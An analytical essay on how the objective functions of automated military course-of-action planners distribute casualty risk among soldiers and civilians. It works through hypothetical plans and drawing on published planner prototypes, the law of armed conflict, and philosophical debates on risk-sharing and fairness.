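# Building a fair distribution of risk into the objectives of AI military planners

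## What a military planner optimises, with a worked case

An automated military planner is a computer program that searches possible ways of carrying out a mission and returns the one that scores best on a stated measure. Military staffs call each candidate a course of action, which specifies which units go where, in what order, with what support and against which targets. Officers have long drawn these up by hand and debated which was best. A program can produce thousands, too many to debate, so its designers have to define in advance, in numbers, what makes one better than another.

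The people who choose a planner's objective also decide, whether they mean to or not, who bears the danger. Two plans may be equally likely to take a bridge but kill different people, such as the soldiers of one company rather than another, or villagers rather than soldiers. If the objective is to minimise total deaths, the program will return the plan with the lowest total even if it puts nearly all of the danger on a single unit or village. Many people think there is something wrong with that, at least when a plan with slightly more deaths would have spread the danger out. It is much less clear exactly what is wrong and how to specify it for a machine.

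### Objectives, constraints and sequences of decisions

An objective is the quantity that designers set the planner to maximise or minimise. A constraint is a condition that a plan must meet for the planner to consider it, however well it scores. Gains elsewhere can make up for a loss counted in the objective, but not for breaking a constraint. For example, if the objective subtracts ten points for every vehicle lost, the planner will give up a vehicle whenever doing so gains more than ten points elsewhere. If a constraint limits losses to three vehicles, the planner will reject any plan that loses a fourth, no matter how many points it gains.

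*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents together draft an air strike by bombers and fighters in a simulator. The system keeps its limits on resources, timing and the logic of the actions separate from the score it gives finished plans. A rule-based checker sends back for repair any draft that breaks these limits. The score is the rate of mission success, minus a weighted sum of aircraft lost and ammunition spent, minus a penalty for straying from the planned routes. The weights therefore determine how many missiles count the same as one lost aircraft.

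Fairness could go into either the objective or the constraints. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, note that optimisation models typically maximise total benefit or minimise total cost. To account for fairness, a modeller can replace that total with a function of all the individual outcomes, so that their spread affects the score. Alternatively, the modeller can keep the total as the objective and allow only plans whose fairness, measured by such a function, reaches a set minimum. Chen and Hooker remark that efficiency is usually easy to formulate, while fairness has several meanings, none of which has a generally accepted mathematical form.

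Most operations unfold in steps, with chance intervening at each. The standard model for planning of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, break into four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the planner, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each other state, and the reward for taking an action in a state. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how matters got there. A solution is a policy, meaning an action for every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In symbols, the value of a state s is

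V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

where R is the reward, T the probability of moving to state s′, and γ a discount on later rewards.

Suppose a company must cross a river. Crossing at once carries a 10 percent chance of losing 20 soldiers, or 2 expected deaths. Waiting for dark lowers the chance to 4 percent, or 0.8 expected deaths, but delays the operation. The planner cannot compare the two options until someone puts a figure on the delay. If the designers treat it as equivalent to 1 death, waiting totals 1.8 and the company waits. If they treat it as 1.5 deaths, waiting totals 2.3 and the company crosses at once. Either way, the designers have decided how many deaths a few hours' delay is worth, perhaps without thinking of it in those terms. Nashed and colleagues make the general point that a reward function converts all good and bad outcomes, whoever they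 affect, into a single unit, and that philosophers still dispute whether anyone can do that in a principled way.

If a planner's states record only the total number of people alive, it cannot treat two companies differently, whatever its reward function, because the states don't show which company suffered the losses. Keeping separate counts requires far more states. For three groups of 100 people, a single total takes 301 values, while three separate counts take 101 × 101 × 101, a little over a million. Designers therefore have a good engineering reason to count people together, though Nashed and colleagues note that designers seldom write down why they chose their states.

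The same survey lists military engagement among the problems that call for sequential planning, and it found little work on fairness in such planning. Researchers had proposed relatively few definitions of fairness that fit an MDP, and as of 2023 there were no published methods for auditing sequential planners for unfair treatment. This is partly because people who study fairness in algorithms have mostly studied predictions, such as who will repay a loan, and compared how errors fall on different groups, while people who study ethics in planning have mostly tried to make machines follow rules of conduct. Some of the first prototypes in ethical planning were military. A planner that distributes risk needs the models used in planning research, along with a way to compare how risk falls on different groups, as fairness researchers do with errors.

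### How current systems count casualties

Military staffs already use AI software on a large scale. Maven, the best-known American system, has more than 100,000 users, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe Maven as an intelligence platform that helps to analyse data and rank possible targets, a task related to planning. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project at the US commands for the Pacific and for Europe, is meant for planning itself. Scale AI claims faster planning in a sponsored page titled *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, but this is a vendor's claim.

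The US Air Force has said more about its DASH experiments, in which companies' planning tools work on invented problems alongside or against military staff. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in the second experiment the tools generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, though not all of the tools' plans would have worked. According to the Department of War, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems within an hour. Colonel John Ohlund, who was in charge, wanted the next round to show risk and the gain or loss of material and opportunity. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account of that round, reports that the tools took "risk, fuel, time constraints, force packaging, and geospatial routing" into account, and that evaluators judged 97 percent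 of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the humans' plans.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also gives reasons to discount the comparison: the organisers had deliberately taken the human participants outside their training, none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. The inclusion of "risk" in Henley's list matters more for the distribution of danger. It is listed as one item beside fuel, and the article does not specify whose risk it is. The published results measure speed and validity and include no casualty figures.

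Research prototypes are more informative, because their makers publish the formulas. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested a language-model planner for the US Army Research Laboratory in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The score adds 10 points for each enemy unit neutralised and each unit that advances over a bridge, and subtracts 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat back across. Losing a scout therefore lowers the score as much as losing a tank unit, and neutralising one enemy unit offsets either loss.

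Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*, go further into detail. Their program, built at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, places up to 16 platoons among 14 areas in the path of an advancing enemy, simulates the fighting, and looks for the placement with the lowest value of

enemy strength remaining + 0.2 × own losses − 0.1 × enemy losses

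The first term estimates the force that could break through. All three terms are measured in "combat value", a scale on which a fully capable armoured battalion counts as 1. Since enemy strength is either lost or left over, the score can be rewritten as 1.1 times the enemy's remaining strength minus 0.2 times one's own side's. The program will therefore accept losing up to 5.5 units of its own side's strength to remove one more unit of the enemy's. Choosing these two weights is a substantial judgment about soldiers' lives.

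For seven platoons, this program's top-ranked plan sends one armoured infantry platoon alone to fight a delaying action where the first enemy forces arrive. Five more wait together where the decisive battle will come, and the one tank platoon takes a third position. This may be sound tactics, but no term in the score depends on whether the losses fall on the platoon in front or are spread over all seven. Schubert and colleagues want to give the commander a choice, so their program groups similar plans and displays the best of each group. By then, however, it has discarded most of the placements it generated, because it keeps only 256 at a time and drops the worst by the same score. A plan that shared the danger more evenly but scored somewhat worse could be dropped before any officer saw it.

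Other published measures follow the same pattern. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) presents *COA-Bench*, a benchmark intended for research and expressly not for operations. It scores a plan as 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk, and applies the same three terms to a humanitarian evacuation as to combat. While building it, the team found that a setting meant to change how the program framed a scenario had no effect on the plans. A concern for fairness written into a program might likewise have no effect. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) divides an army among several fights to maximise total enemy losses or, in variants, the number of battlefields cleared or the total of its own survivors. Park and colleagues propose comparing plans by probability of success, estimated damage rates and reliability.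 They also recommend that planners for large formations represent each unit by an index of combat power, without modelling individual soldiers. A planner built this way has no estimate of any individual's chance of death.

These scores therefore count a side's own losses as a total, where the formula shows them, and none has a separate term for civilian deaths. The mathematics for protecting the worst-off group of people is already available. Huang and colleagues test their planner on an easier and a harder version of the same battle and report the lower of the two success rates as its "robust" success. The same method, applied to groups of people instead of scenarios, would score a plan by how the worst-off group fares.

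Evaluations of military models have not filled the gap either. *WARBENCH* (2026) observes that they still rely mainly on traditional measures of tactical success. A model rewarded only for enemy casualties or ground gained could repeat the old errors of attrition warfare. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found no earlier simulation that assessed the legal and moral risk of language models' choice of targets.

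No public source from 2025 or 2026 appears to document a fielded system whose objective depends on how risk is distributed among people. Park and colleagues stress that security restrictions keep the details of real systems out of public view, so a ministry could have such a planner without announcing it, though the published prototypes give little reason to expect one.

### The two legal rules

The law of armed conflict already limits which plans a planner may return. The rule of distinction requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. This constraint is easier to state than to apply, but it means the planner must reject any plan that makes the village a target, however high the plan scores.

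Proportionality governs the harm that an attack on a legitimate military target does to civilians nearby. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, prohibits an attack if the expected "incidental loss of civilian life, injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects", or some combination of these, would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) reports general agreement that the rule is also part of customary law, which binds states that never ratified the treaty, although lawyers differ on whether the customary rule has the same wording.

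Gillard explains that a commander applies the proportionality rule by assigning one weight to the expected civilian harm and another to the expected military advantage, then judging whether the harm is excessive compared with the advantage. She considers "excessive" a wide standard but not an indeterminate one. The treaty sets no numerical limit, though armed forces often adopt stricter limits of their own as policy. In a planner, the rule would therefore look like a constraint on expected civilian harm, with a threshold that rises with the importance of the target.

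Neither rule determines how to divide the remaining danger. Proportionality compares total civilian harm with military advantage. It does not address whether that harm falls on one village or ten, and it leaves the division of risk between two companies of soldiers entirely to the commander.

### Four plans for one operation

Suppose an operation endangers company A and company B, both on the planner's own side, and the civilians of village C. Each group has 100 people, and everyone within a group runs the same risk. Individual risk is one person's chance of being killed under a given plan, and expected deaths are the sum of everyone's individual risks. Because each group has 100 people, its expected deaths equal each member's risk as a percentage, so 20 expected deaths in company A means that each of its soldiers has a 20 percent chance of dying. The planner has found four plans, all equally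 likely to succeed.

| Plan | Deaths in A | Deaths in B | Deaths in C | Total | Highest individual risk | Sum of squared risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 22 | 20% | 402 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10% | 300 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | 5 | 25 | 14% | 257 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 20 | 16% | 264 |

The case assumes that legal advisers have cleared all four plans, though whether Plan 4 should be cleared is open to argument. Besides meeting the proportionality requirement, planners must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, and Plan 1 would achieve the same result as Plan 4 with one expected death in the village instead of 16. How much danger soldiers must accept to protect civilians is disputed, and the case does not settle that question.

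Total expected deaths don't reflect how risk is distributed. Under Plan 2, 300 people each run a 10 percent risk of death, which makes 30 expected deaths. A plan that sent 30 of them to certain death and kept the other 270 safe would also make 30, so a planner that minimised the total would rate the two plans equally. The total stays the same if two people exchange their risks, so nobody's life counts for more than anybody else's. Most people would want to keep that feature, at least among people with the same status. The total also stays the same if danger moves from many people onto a few. People who object to loading risk onto one unit are objecting to this second feature, which can be removed without losing the first.

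Four rules, each of which a reasonable person might propose, give four different answers.

- If the planner minimises total expected deaths, it returns Plan 4, with 20.
- If it minimises the highest individual risk, it returns Plan 2, under which nobody faces more than 10 percent.
- If it minimises the sum of the squared risks, it returns Plan 3. Squaring makes a large risk count for more than its size, so Plan 1 scores 400 + 1 + 1 = 402, Plan 2 scores 100 + 100 + 100 = 300, Plan 3 scores 196 + 36 + 25 = 257, and Plan 4 scores 4 + 4 + 256 = 264.
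- If it minimises the total but may consider only plans with at most 5 expected civilian deaths, Plans 2 and 4 drop out, and it returns Plan 1 with 22 deaths in preference to Plan 3 with 25.

The first three rules have different objectives. The fourth has the same objective as the first but adds a constraint, and it is the only rule that depends on whether the people in C are civilians.

Plan 4 has 20 expected deaths. Plan 1 has 2 more, Plan 3 has 5 more and Plan 2 has 10 more. Operations researchers call this excess the "price of fairness", meaning the extra expected deaths that someone accepts in order to distribute the risk more fairly. The table does not show whether an equal distribution justifies 10 more expected deaths.

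A score that counts only losses on the planner's own side, as several published scores do, would also return Plan 4. Those losses are 21 under Plan 1, 20 under Plans 2 and 3, and 4 under Plan 4. The result matches the first rule's answer only by coincidence. With no civilian term and no constraint, the planner would still return Plan 4 if all hundred villagers were certain to die under it.

The third rule's result depends on a small difference, 257 against 264, and planners work from estimates. If the forecast for the village under Plan 4 were 15 deaths instead of 16, that plan's sum of squares would fall to 233, and the third rule would return Plan 4 as well.

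## Deciding whose risk counts and how to group people

In the worked case, three of the four rules count a villager's death the same as a soldier's, and all four assume that everyone in a group of 100 runs the same risk. A designer has to decide how much each person's death counts and how to group people before choosing a rule, because the planner can only compare the people and groups in its model.

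### Who is in the count

Leaving a group out of an objective gives its deaths a weight of zero. The worked case does this to enemy soldiers, who have no column in the table. The Swedish program described earlier goes further and improves a plan's score for enemy losses. This makes military sense as a measure of strength removed, but if designers reward enemy deaths as such, the planner will rank killing a garrison above accepting its surrender, even when either would open the bridge.

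Enemy fighters are lawful targets only while they can fight. *Collateral kids* (Provost and Wijenayake, 2024) points out that the law protects combatants once they are wounded, sick, shipwrecked or captured. During an operation, the same person can therefore change from a target to someone whose death counts against the plan. A planner will miss this change unless its state representation includes it.

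For everyone else the designer needs a positive weight. The hardest one to set is the weight of a civilian relative to a soldier.

### What a weight on civilian deaths does

Suppose each civilian death counts as w soldier deaths. A plan's weighted death toll is then its expected soldier deaths plus w times its expected civilian deaths, which is 4 + 16w for Plan 4 and 21 + w for Plan 1. The two tolls are equal when 15w = 17, or w = 17/15 (about 1.13). The planner returns Plan 4 when w is below that figure and Plan 1 when w is above it.

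| Weight w | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Planner returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 20 | 20 | 4 | Plan 4 |
| 1 | 22 | 30 | 25 | 20 | Plan 4 |
| 1.2 | 22.2 | 32 | 26 | 23.2 | Plan 1 |
| 2 | 23 | 40 | 30 | 36 | Plan 1 |
| 5 | 26 | 70 | 45 | 84 | Plan 1 |

Under Plan 1, 15 fewer villagers and 17 more soldiers die than under Plan 4, so the planner prefers Plan 1 only if a villager counts for more than 17/15 (about 1.13) of a soldier. A designer who thinks civilians should count "slightly more" therefore has to say whether that means 10 percent or 20, because a weight of 1.1 selects Plan 4 and a weight of 1.2 selects Plan 1. The break-even weight also depends on the forecasts. If Plan 4 were expected to kill 15 villagers instead of 16, the break-even weight would rise to 17/14 (about 1.21), and a weight of 1.2 would select Plan 4.

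No civilian weight w makes the planner choose Plan 3, because Plan 3 beats Plan 1 only when w is below 0.25 and beats Plan 4 only when w is above about 1.45. Raising w moves the planner directly from the plan that is worst for the village to the plan that is worst for company A. A designer who wants Plan 3 as a compromise needs a different kind of objective or a constraint.

### How much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians

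Lawyers cannot supply w, because the laws of war require "feasible" precautions without defining them or specifying how much risk soldiers must take (Luban, 2011, *Risk Taking and Force Protection*). Armies still have to decide how much risk to accept. In the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO aircraft bombed from high altitude to avoid anti-aircraft fire, which reportedly made the bombing less precise. By Luban's figures, NATO suffered no combat deaths, while its strikes killed more than a thousand civilians, and perhaps several thousand.

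Luban also points out that such a choice is hard to describe neutrally. Saying that Plan 4 "offloads risk onto villagers" makes its soldiers sound like cowards, while saying that Plan 1 has soldiers "braving extra risk" makes them sound like heroes. Each description assumes a baseline of normal conduct, which is what people disagree about. A weighted sum avoids this problem because it compares totals and has no baseline, but it also ignores who imposes the danger on whom, which several of the philosophers in this dispute think is the central issue.

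The American political theorist Michael Walzer holds that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians. As Luban explains his argument, soldiers must intend *not* to kill civilians, which takes action. Merely not intending civilian deaths isn't enough, because anyone can narrow his intention and then do what he was going to do anyway. Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a soldier in the First World War who had orders to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first, though any Germans inside could then have come out shooting.

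Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit use a series of cases to extend the duty to the other side's civilians. In the first, fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, seize an Israeli kibbutz, and the Israeli army has to retake it with Israeli hostages inside. The soldiers should take risks to spare the hostages. They should surely do the same if the hostages are visiting Americans, whether they support Israel or protest against it. In the last case, the hostages are Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as shields. Only the hostages' nationality and opinions have changed, so the duty should be the same. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* calls this position the “as-if” thesis, meaning that a commander should judge civilian harm as if the civilians were citizens of the commander's own state.

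For a planner, the as-if thesis gives civilians on every side the same weight but doesn't determine w. Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, quote Walzer as wanting soldiers to minimise civilian deaths "even at some risk to themselves", short of endangering the mission. The closest rule would be to pick the plan with the fewest civilian deaths among those that keep every soldier's risk below a ceiling. The planner returns Plan 1 with a ceiling of 20 percent, Plan 3 with 15 percent, Plan 2 with 10 percent, and Plan 4 with 5 percent, and "some risk" is compatible with all four.

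Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, a former chief of Israeli military intelligence, make this objection. They argue that if the phrase has no fixed meaning, commanders will each interpret it as they like, and that soldiers are entitled to a clear answer when they ask why the state is endangering them. The objection is a good one, but their own distinction between "justified" and "excessive" risk doesn't include a figure either.

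Kasher and Yadlin base their view on the state's duty to its soldiers, who are citizens in uniform and, in Israel, often conscripts. They hold that a democracy's highest duty is to protect its citizens' lives. Defending the country can justify sending soldiers into danger, but in their view the state has no comparable justification for adding to that danger to spare people who live beside terrorists in territory it doesn't control, once the army has warned those people to leave. Luban sets out the resulting order of priority: civilians who are the state's own or under its effective control, then its soldiers, then other civilians. Kasher and Yadlin deny that this amounts to a "zero risk" policy. They accept the proportionality rule and require further efforts to reduce civilian harm, such as the more than 150,000 telephone warnings Israel made during its 2008–2009 Gaza operation.

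This view gives the planner an order of priority, whereas Walzer's gives it a ceiling. If village C lies outside the state's control, the planner first minimizes soldier deaths and returns Plan 4, in which 4 soldiers die. If legal advisers judge Plan 4's civilian toll excessive, Plans 2 and 3 tie at 20 soldier deaths each, and the planner returns Plan 3 because fewer civilians die. If the army already controls the village, the planner minimizes civilian deaths first and returns Plan 1.

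Kasher and Yadlin also count lower risk to soldiers as part of the military advantage in the proportionality test. Australia and New Zealand declared something similar when they ratified the 1977 treaty, although Provost and Wijenayake report that many practitioners of the law do not favour the idea. A designer who adopts the idea should watch for double counting, because the 17 soldiers whom Plan 4 saves compared with Plan 1 would both raise the limit on civilian deaths and improve the plan's score.

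Margalit and Walzer replied in a 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books that an attacking army has no effective control over the ground it attacks, or it would not need to attack, but that it does control the risk it imposes. They doubted that warnings were enough, because when the US army told people in Vietnam to leave certain areas, some stayed. These people were old or sick, were looking after someone who was, feared looters, or had nowhere to go. Margalit and Walzer agreed that a state owes its own citizens more in other respects, such as health care, but their claim concerned only the people whom its soldiers might kill.

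In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, the moral philosopher Jeff McMahan (2010) argues that a state's duty to its soldiers can't give them permission to harm people they would otherwise have to leave alone. He imagines a mother who sends her son on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even if bystanders get hurt. She has a special duty to protect him, but her instruction can't give him that permission. This seems right, and it removes the main argument for ranking soldiers above foreign civilians. Soldiers may still fairly demand to know how much extra risk the state will ask of them.

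McMahan doesn't think Margalit and Walzer have the right reasons either. In their view, all civilians have the same immunity because they are civilians. McMahan thinks immunity comes in degrees, depending on whether people are liable to harm through their own conduct and whether they stand to benefit from the operation. Suppose a government holds 100 innocent civilians and will kill 50 of them at random. Rescuers can save them using a method that kills five of the 100 or one that kills five neutral bystanders. McMahan says they should choose the first, because it raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50 to 95 percent, while the bystanders would gain nothing from the rescue.

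McMahan allows soldiers to shift some risk onto the people they are rescuing, but gives several reasons against shifting much of it. Taking risks is a soldier's job, as it is a firefighter's. Killing someone is generally worse than allowing someone, even oneself, to die. And soldiers who defend their own country usually have ties to the people they protect. McMahan therefore condemns the Kosovo bombing, in which NATO shifted nearly all the risk onto others, including the Albanian civilians it was trying to save.

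A planner built on this view would need information missing from the worked case, including the risk villagers face without the operation. Suppose the enemy will kill 40 of the 100 villagers unless the operation succeeds. Plan 4 cuts each villager's risk from 40 percent to 16, so the villagers are beneficiaries and may have to bear some of the danger. If the enemy would kill only 10, Plan 4 raises each villager's risk from 10 percent to 16, while Plan 1 still lowers it to 1. The villagers are then victims of Plan 4 but beneficiaries of Plan 1, so the planner has to weight their risk differently for each plan. It would also need separate forecasts of villagers killed by its own side's fire and villagers killed by the enemy, and would have to weight the first more heavily.

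Margalit and Walzer defend their scheme by arguing that the line between combatants and noncombatants is the only morally relevant one that all sides in a war can agree on. This is also the best argument against McMahan's scheme, and McMahan concedes much of it when it comes to law. Nearly all soldiers believe their own cause is just, so if the law let the just side give less weight to harm to some enemy civilians, both sides would do it. McMahan would therefore keep an absolute legal ban on intentional attacks on civilians and a strict limit on unintended harm. The same problem applies to a planner, because no army would tell its software that its own war was unjust. A designer can use the forecasts of who benefits and whose weapons do the killing, but should not give less weight to civilians whom the program classifies as liable.

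*Distributing the Harm of Just Wars* (van Goozen, 2021) defends a simpler starting point, that combatants and enemy non-combatants should share the risk of harm equally. A planner applying this principle would minimise the gap between the average soldier's risk and the average villager's. That gap is 9.5 percentage points under Plan 1, 0 under Plan 2, 5 under Plan 3 and 14 under Plan 4, so the planner selects Plan 2.

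Plans 2 and 3 both lead to 20 soldier deaths, but Plan 2 kills five more villagers. Plan 2 only shifts soldier deaths from company A to company B, so the extra villager deaths make risk more equal between soldiers and civilians without reducing the number of soldiers killed. McMahan holds that merely spreading a burden onto bystanders without reducing it is wrong. But Van Goozen calls equality a baseline, which suggests that other reasons can justify departing from it. A designer could first discard any plan that kills more civilians than another plan with the same number of soldier deaths. This removes Plan 2, and the equal-risk rule then selects Plan 3.

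Equal risk also depends on how many people are in each group. If the designer draws the boundary of C around a district of 1,000 people, and Plan 4 still kills the same 16 people, the average risk in the district is 1.6 percent, slightly less than the soldiers' 2 percent. The equal-risk rule now selects Plan 4.

### Averages that hide a dangerous half

Grouping soldiers can mislead in the same way. Suppose that under Plan 3 half of company A leads the assault at a 24 percent risk of death while the other half waits in reserve at 4 percent. The company still expects 12 + 2 = 14 deaths, an average risk of 14 percent. A casualty cap of 15 percent per company would allow the plan, although 50 soldiers face a risk well above the cap.

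Total deaths haven't changed, but any score that depends on the spread of risk has. Plan 3's highest individual risk is now 24 percent. Its sum of squares rises from 257 to 357, because the average of 24² and 4² is 296, whereas the square of their average is 196. Plan 3 now ranks behind Plan 4 at 264 and Plan 2 at 300. If the other groups are uniform, the sum-of-squares rule now selects Plan 4, which puts 16 deaths on the village. Averaging always errs by making a plan look more even than it is.

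Finer groups help, but a plan can look fair under each of two sensible groupings and still be unfair where they overlap. Under Plan 2, each company averages a 10 percent risk. Suppose half of each company travels on foot and half in vehicles, and the foot soldiers of company A and the vehicle crews of company B each face a 20 percent risk while the rest face none. Both companies still average 10 percent, as do foot soldiers and vehicle crews overall, so checking by company and then by role would not reveal the disparity.

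In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), Kearns and colleagues studied how a classifier, a program that sorts people into categories such as accepted and rejected, can treat every listed group fairly and still treat some combination of those groups very unfairly. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in later experiments, common methods for making classifiers fair frequently had this fault.

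Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no characteristics already give 1,024 of them. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a mistreated subgroup is as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts a label somewhat better than chance, even if no rule predicts it perfectly. If a classifier treats a subgroup unusually, belonging to that subgroup helps predict the classifier's decisions, so a program that is good at finding predictors will also find mistreated subgroups. The problem is hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine-learning methods usually work. Kearns and colleagues set up a game in which a Learner looks for the most useful classifier and an Auditor keeps finding the subgroup that classifier treats worst, until they reach the best classifier that is fair to the subgroups.

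Designers could audit a planner in a similar way. They would simulate a plan many times, record who dies, and train a second program to predict the deaths from rank, role, vehicle and position. If being on foot in company A strongly predicted death, they could add that group to the model. If the planner already had a separate risk estimate for each person, they could sort people by risk instead of training a second program. But such estimates are often a unit's average copied to each of its members, which hides differences within the unit. The audit also doesn't show whether a difference is unfair or necessary. An assault platoon runs more risk than a reserve because it is assaulting, and someone has to judge whether that justifies the difference.

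### Who counts as a civilian

A civilian weight protects only the people whom the planner labels as civilians. Suppose 25 of the 100 villagers are men who are presumed to be fighters, so the planner gives their deaths no weight. The count of civilian deaths falls from 16 to 12 under Plan 4 and from 1 to 0.75 under Plan 1, so the break-even weight rises from 1.13 to about 1.51. A planner with w = 1.3 now returns Plan 4 instead of Plan 1, even though the weight and each plan's danger to the villagers are unchanged.

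American forces have made this presumption in practice. Provost and Wijenayake recount that on 21 February 2010, a US drone crew was watching three pickup trucks carrying about 30 people in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. Image analysts in Florida reported "military-age males" and a possible weapon, and then one or two children. The drone crew resented the mention of children, and the analysts changed it to "adolescents", which one of them took to cover ages 7 to 13. The order to attack did not mention children. Helicopters killed between 16 and 23 people and injured 12 more, including children aged 5, 12 and 14. A military investigation concluded that everyone in the trucks was a civilian.

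The same presumption has shaped casualty records. Provost and Wijenayake cite a 2012 New York Times report that the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants. An officer involved in targeting in Afghanistan said the dead were labelled "enemy killed in action" unless evidence showed otherwise. Records of one five-month operation list 35 intended targets and about 200 people under that label. The US armed forces never defined "military age". Some people took the threshold to be 16, but one informant put it at around 12 in Afghanistan. The 2023 revision of the US Law of War Manual specifies that being a military-aged male is not enough, without further information, to make someone a target.

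Old records could carry the error into new software. If designers calibrate a planner's casualty forecasts on data that list unidentified dead men as enemies, the planner will predict too few civilian deaths from the next strike, whatever the current manual says. Counting a man who is 70 percent likely to be a civilian as 0.7 of a civilian doesn't fully solve the problem. Provost and Wijenayake explain that the law requires an attacker without conclusive evidence to presume that people near a target are civilians, even if it suspects that some are fighters. A planner that follows the law would therefore count that man as one full civilian.

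### Whether children should count for more

Most legal experts assume that all civilians count equally in the proportionality test. Provost and Wijenayake argue that the law already requires an attacker to give more weight to children when it can reasonably tell that they are present. Treaties give children special protection in many other situations, and explosions injure them more severely than they injure adults. The law also ranks objects, so harm to a historic bridge counts for more than harm to an ordinary one. The ten current and former members of armed forces they interviewed differed in practice, but none seemed indifferent to children in a strike zone.

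Provost and Wijenayake give no number. They quote Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli army, complaining that he couldn't tell from the rule whether a dead child equals one dead adult or five. Even a modest figure could change the planner's choice. If 40 of the 100 villagers are children, and an adult villager counts the same as a soldier, the planner switches from Plan 4 to Plan 1 once a child counts for more than 1⅓ adults.

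Critics object that weighting harm to children more heavily discriminates against other civilians, especially men, and leads towards treating some civilian lives as worth less. Provost and Wijenayake answer that extra protection for children takes nothing away from adults and only increases the number of attacks that a commander has to reconsider. That is true when the commander is considering a single attack, because a heavier weight can only count against it. But a planner chooses among alternatives, so the weight can shift harm from children to adults. If one route would kill three children and another four adults, equal weights select the first route, and a child weight above 1⅓ selects the second. To avoid this, a designer would have to let the planner choose with equal weights and apply the child weight only afterwards, to test whether the attack should go ahead.

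## Deciding whether to equalise chances or outcomes

The table of four plans lists each person's chance of dying, which differs from whether that person dies. Suppose companies A and B have the same training and equipment, so they could swap roles in Plan 1. A coin toss could then decide which company takes the dangerous role. Before the toss, every soldier in both companies has a 10.5 percent chance of dying, the average of 20 and 1 percent. After the operation, about 20 soldiers from one company are dead and about one from the other.

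Fairness ex ante is fairness in people's chances before the event, and the toss makes the soldiers' chances equal. Fairness ex post is fairness in what happens to people, and by that standard the toss is no better than Plan 1. Designers have to specify which of the two the planner should pursue, because the same rule can give different answers. For example, a planner might minimise the sum of squares, with the coin toss added to the four plans as a fifth option. If it averages the chances first, the toss scores 10.5² + 10.5² + 1² = 221.5, which beats Plan 3's 257, so the planner chooses the toss. If it scores each result of the toss separately and then averages the scores, both results score 402, so the average is also 402 and the planner chooses Plan 3.

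The toss leads to 22 expected deaths and Plan 3 to 25, so the ex ante version also does better on total deaths here. The toss's highest individual risk is almost as low as Plan 2's 10 percent, with eight fewer expected deaths. But under the toss, one company still takes a heavy loss every time.

### Diamond's coin toss

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that a society that is rational about risk and respects its members' preferences must rank policies by a weighted sum of everyone's expected utility. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that such a sum assigns no value to the fairness of a lottery. Segal illustrates this in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections* with two patients who need the same kidney. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1, and the other has a utility of 0. Giving the kidney to either patient outright yields a total of 1 + 0 = 1, and tossing a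 coin yields ½ + ½ = 1. The sum therefore ranks all three policies equally, yet many people think the toss is better because it gives both patients what Diamond called a "fair shake".

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, trace the conflict to what they call state dominance, the principle that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes however the world turns out. If the coin lands heads, the first patient gets the kidney, and if it lands tails, the second does. Neither outcome is better than giving the kidney to the first patient, so by this principle the toss can't be better either. Nor can it be better under any theory that first assigns a value to each final outcome without regard to its chance and then combines the values, however heavily the theory penalises inequality.

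A standard MDP planner works this way. It values a coin toss between two actions at the average of their values, which can't exceed the larger one. The planner may therefore rate the toss as equal to the better action, but never above it.

The philosopher John Broome replies to Diamond that receiving a kidney through a fair procedure is a different outcome from receiving it without one, and that a theory may value the two differently. To apply this to a planner, a designer would record in the state whether a draw took place and attach a reward to it. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in the reply but point out that it leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes, and whether this can be done without contradiction. They prefer to treat chances as things that people can value in themselves, so that a 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more than half the value of getting one. On either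 approach, the designer still has to decide how many extra expected deaths a fair draw is worth.

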